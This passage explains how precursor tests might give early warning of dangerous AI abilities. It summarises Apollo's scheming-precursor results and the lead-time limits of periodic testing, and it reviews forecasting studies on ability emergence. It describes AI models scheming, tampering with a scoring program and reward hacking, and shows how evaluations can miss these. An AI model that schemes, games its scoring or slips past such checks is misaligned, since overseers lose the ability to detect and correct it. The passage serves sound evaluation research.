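A warning system needs a threshold. Suppose a developer raises the alarm when a model averages at least 0.3 on the precursor tests, and considers a scheming score above 0.1 dangerous. A model that scores 0.2 on the precursors and 0.4 on scheming is a miss, because it became dangerous without setting off the alarm. A model that scores 0.5 on the precursors and 0 on scheming sets off a false alarm. Misses are usually worse, because the developer has no reason to prepare.

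Apollo tested every combination of ten precursor thresholds and ten scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some combinations produced few misses, but often for nearly trivial reasons, such as counting only scheming scores above 0.85 as dangerous. Many of the more useful combinations produced misses. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions, even though it had chosen the thresholds after seeing the results. A developer relying on the tests would have to choose them in advance.

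Results on the easy precursor tests somewhat predicted results on the easy scheming tests, but the hard precursor tests were useless or misleading as predictors. Apollo had expected models to do better on precursors than on scheming, because the precursor abilities should come first. Models mostly did so on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones.

According to Apollo, the hard precursor tasks each required a single unexpected insight. Software rarely alters a model's words as it writes them, so even very capable models didn't think to check for a filter, and scored zero. When nearly every model scores zero, the scores don't show which models are close to scheming. The dogs that followed the container failed for a similar reason.

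If that explanation is right, the misses are weak evidence about whether scheming requires self-reasoning. A model that schemes after failing a self-reasoning test may still have the ability, or scheming may not require it, and we can't tell which from the scores. Comparing scores also gives only a rough idea of which ability comes first, because the result depends on how hard each test is. The same problem applies to the order in which abilities appeared in Aw and colleagues' vision model.

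The false alarms are even harder to interpret. If the precursor appears before scheming does, a developer should see models that have the precursor but don't yet scheme. Apollo compared finished models rather than following one model as it developed, so it could not tell an early warning from a mistaken one.

Apollo calls the analysis less rigorous than a published paper and cautions that other sets of precursor tests may work better. It also notes that its scheming tests measure inclination as well as ability. A capable model that is not inclined to scheme would score low, which weakens any link between these scores and scores on tests of ability alone.

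Its main advice is to test for the dangerous ability directly where possible. This avoids having to guess which simpler abilities matter, but it gives less warning, because a model that passes a direct test already has the ability. Testing easier versions of the dangerous task may be a reasonable compromise. A model that tampers with a scoring program only when someone points out the flaw is probably closer to tampering unaided than a model that fails even with that help.

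### How much warning a precursor can give

Even a perfect precursor test is useless as a warning if the dangerous ability follows too quickly. The lead time is the interval between when a model could first pass the precursor test and when the dangerous ability appears. Because the dangerous ability requires the precursor, it can't appear first, but it could appear at the same time or soon after.

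*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes three possible outcomes. In the intended one, the precursor ability appears long enough before the dangerous ability for a test to detect it and for the developer to add safeguards. In another, the gap between the two is shorter than expected, and the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. In the worst case there is no gap, for instance because a third factor produces both abilities at once.

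Suppose the lead time is two months and a developer tests every three months, on January 1 and April 1. How much warning the developer gets depends on when the precursor appears:

| Precursor appears | Dangerous ability appears | Warning from the April 1 test |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | March 15 | None |
| February 15 | April 15 | Two weeks |
| March 15 | May 15 | Six weeks |

If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between the tests, the developer gets some warning two times out of three. If new safeguards take a month to build, the warning is long enough only when the precursor appears in March, or one time in three. In general, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1,

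chance of enough warning = (lead time − time needed) / testing interval.

Monthly tests would bring this chance to (2 − 1)/1, or 100 percent, if they never missed the precursor. But only one monthly test would come early enough to leave a full month's warning, so if it misses the precursor half the time, the chance drops to 50 percent. Testing every two weeks would raise it to 75 percent if the errors were independent. Repeating a test like Apollo's hard ones would help much less, because a model that didn't look for a filter last time probably won't this time either.

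The average lead time can also be misleading. If the lead time is one month in half of cases and three months in the other half, the average is two months, but monthly tests leave enough time only in the three-month cases.

Google DeepMind has tried to address this problem by setting alert thresholds low enough to warn of a dangerous level of ability that a model might reach before its next assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for not specifying how large this safety buffer is or what determines how often it tests. Part of the testing schedule also depended on noticing a meaningful jump in ability, which may by then be too large for the safeguards.

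Abilities can also jump without new training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a security test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first could exploit only 5 percent of the software flaws of a certain kind. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Such an improvement could bring out a precursor and a dangerous ability on the same day.

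Training text is a plausible third factor in tampering by language models, because a model can learn several of the relevant abilities from it in the same period. A test for one ability might then give no warning of the others.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Developers would need a smaller safety buffer if they could predict when an ability will emerge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that specific abilities can appear suddenly even while overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

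Part of the difficulty is that chance affects when a model acquires an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined copies of small language models saved throughout training. The ten models of each size differed only in their random starting values. The same ability, such as continuing a repeated sequence, appeared abruptly at different times in different models. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did.

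The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. But for most of training the saved versions were 1,000 steps apart, so a precursor with a shorter lead time would have seemed to appear with the ability.

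Researchers have found internal changes that come before an ability, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually find the mechanism behind an ability in the finished model and then trace it back through earlier versions, so they already know that the ability appeared and what to look for. One forecast that Barez and colleagues review predicts reward hacking from signs such as the reward model's uncertainty and the variety of the outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rank the first as riskier 82 percent of the time.

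In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) made advance predictions about induction, which lets a model that has seen "A B C A B" predict that C comes next. Its known precursor is a component that attends to the previous item in a sequence. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting values, and induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, and the models acquired it in almost the same order as they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977).

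A rule based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the models equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps because it was detecting the jump as it began. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a test gives useful warning, and Howe argues that researchers should always report the lead time as well.

Howe could also count false alarms better than Apollo, which compared finished models. In 15 more runs, Howe made induction impossible to acquire, either by removing all repetition from the training data or by giving the model one layer instead of two. Any alarm in these runs would have been false, because more training would not have produced the ability, and no alarms occurred. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new models, some with a different design and some trained on a different artificial language. The forecast range included the actual time in 19 of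 20 cases.

Next, Howe tried to break the rule with a language in which attending to the previous item was useful in itself. The precursor appeared in all ten models that could not acquire induction, so the rule gave a false alarm for each. A stricter rule, which also required the first signs of the ability in the model's behavior, gave no false alarms for those ten. In models that could acquire induction, the stricter rule gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

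The fixed lead of 975 steps did not hold under all training conditions either. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the lead 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to emergence, about 84 percent, so that

time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm.

An alarm at step 5,000 predicts that the ability will emerge at around step 5,950. Howe tested this rule on five new models trained at a different learning rate, and all five acquired the ability within the predicted range. If the same fraction held for an ability that took 100 days of training to emerge, the alarm would come around day 84, and a developer who tested every three months would probably miss it.

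Howe doesn't consider the method ready for frontier models. Induction has a well-understood precursor, but most abilities that worry safety researchers do not. Companies typically train a large model only once, so they have no matching runs with the ability blocked and can't measure false alarms. Changes to the training method can make the calibration inaccurate, and nobody knows why the fraction is 84 percent or whether it holds for other abilities and designs.

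The problem that Howe created with the second language would also arise for precursors of tampering. The abilities that might serve as precursors are useful for ordinary programming, so an alarm based on them would go off for almost any competent coding agent.
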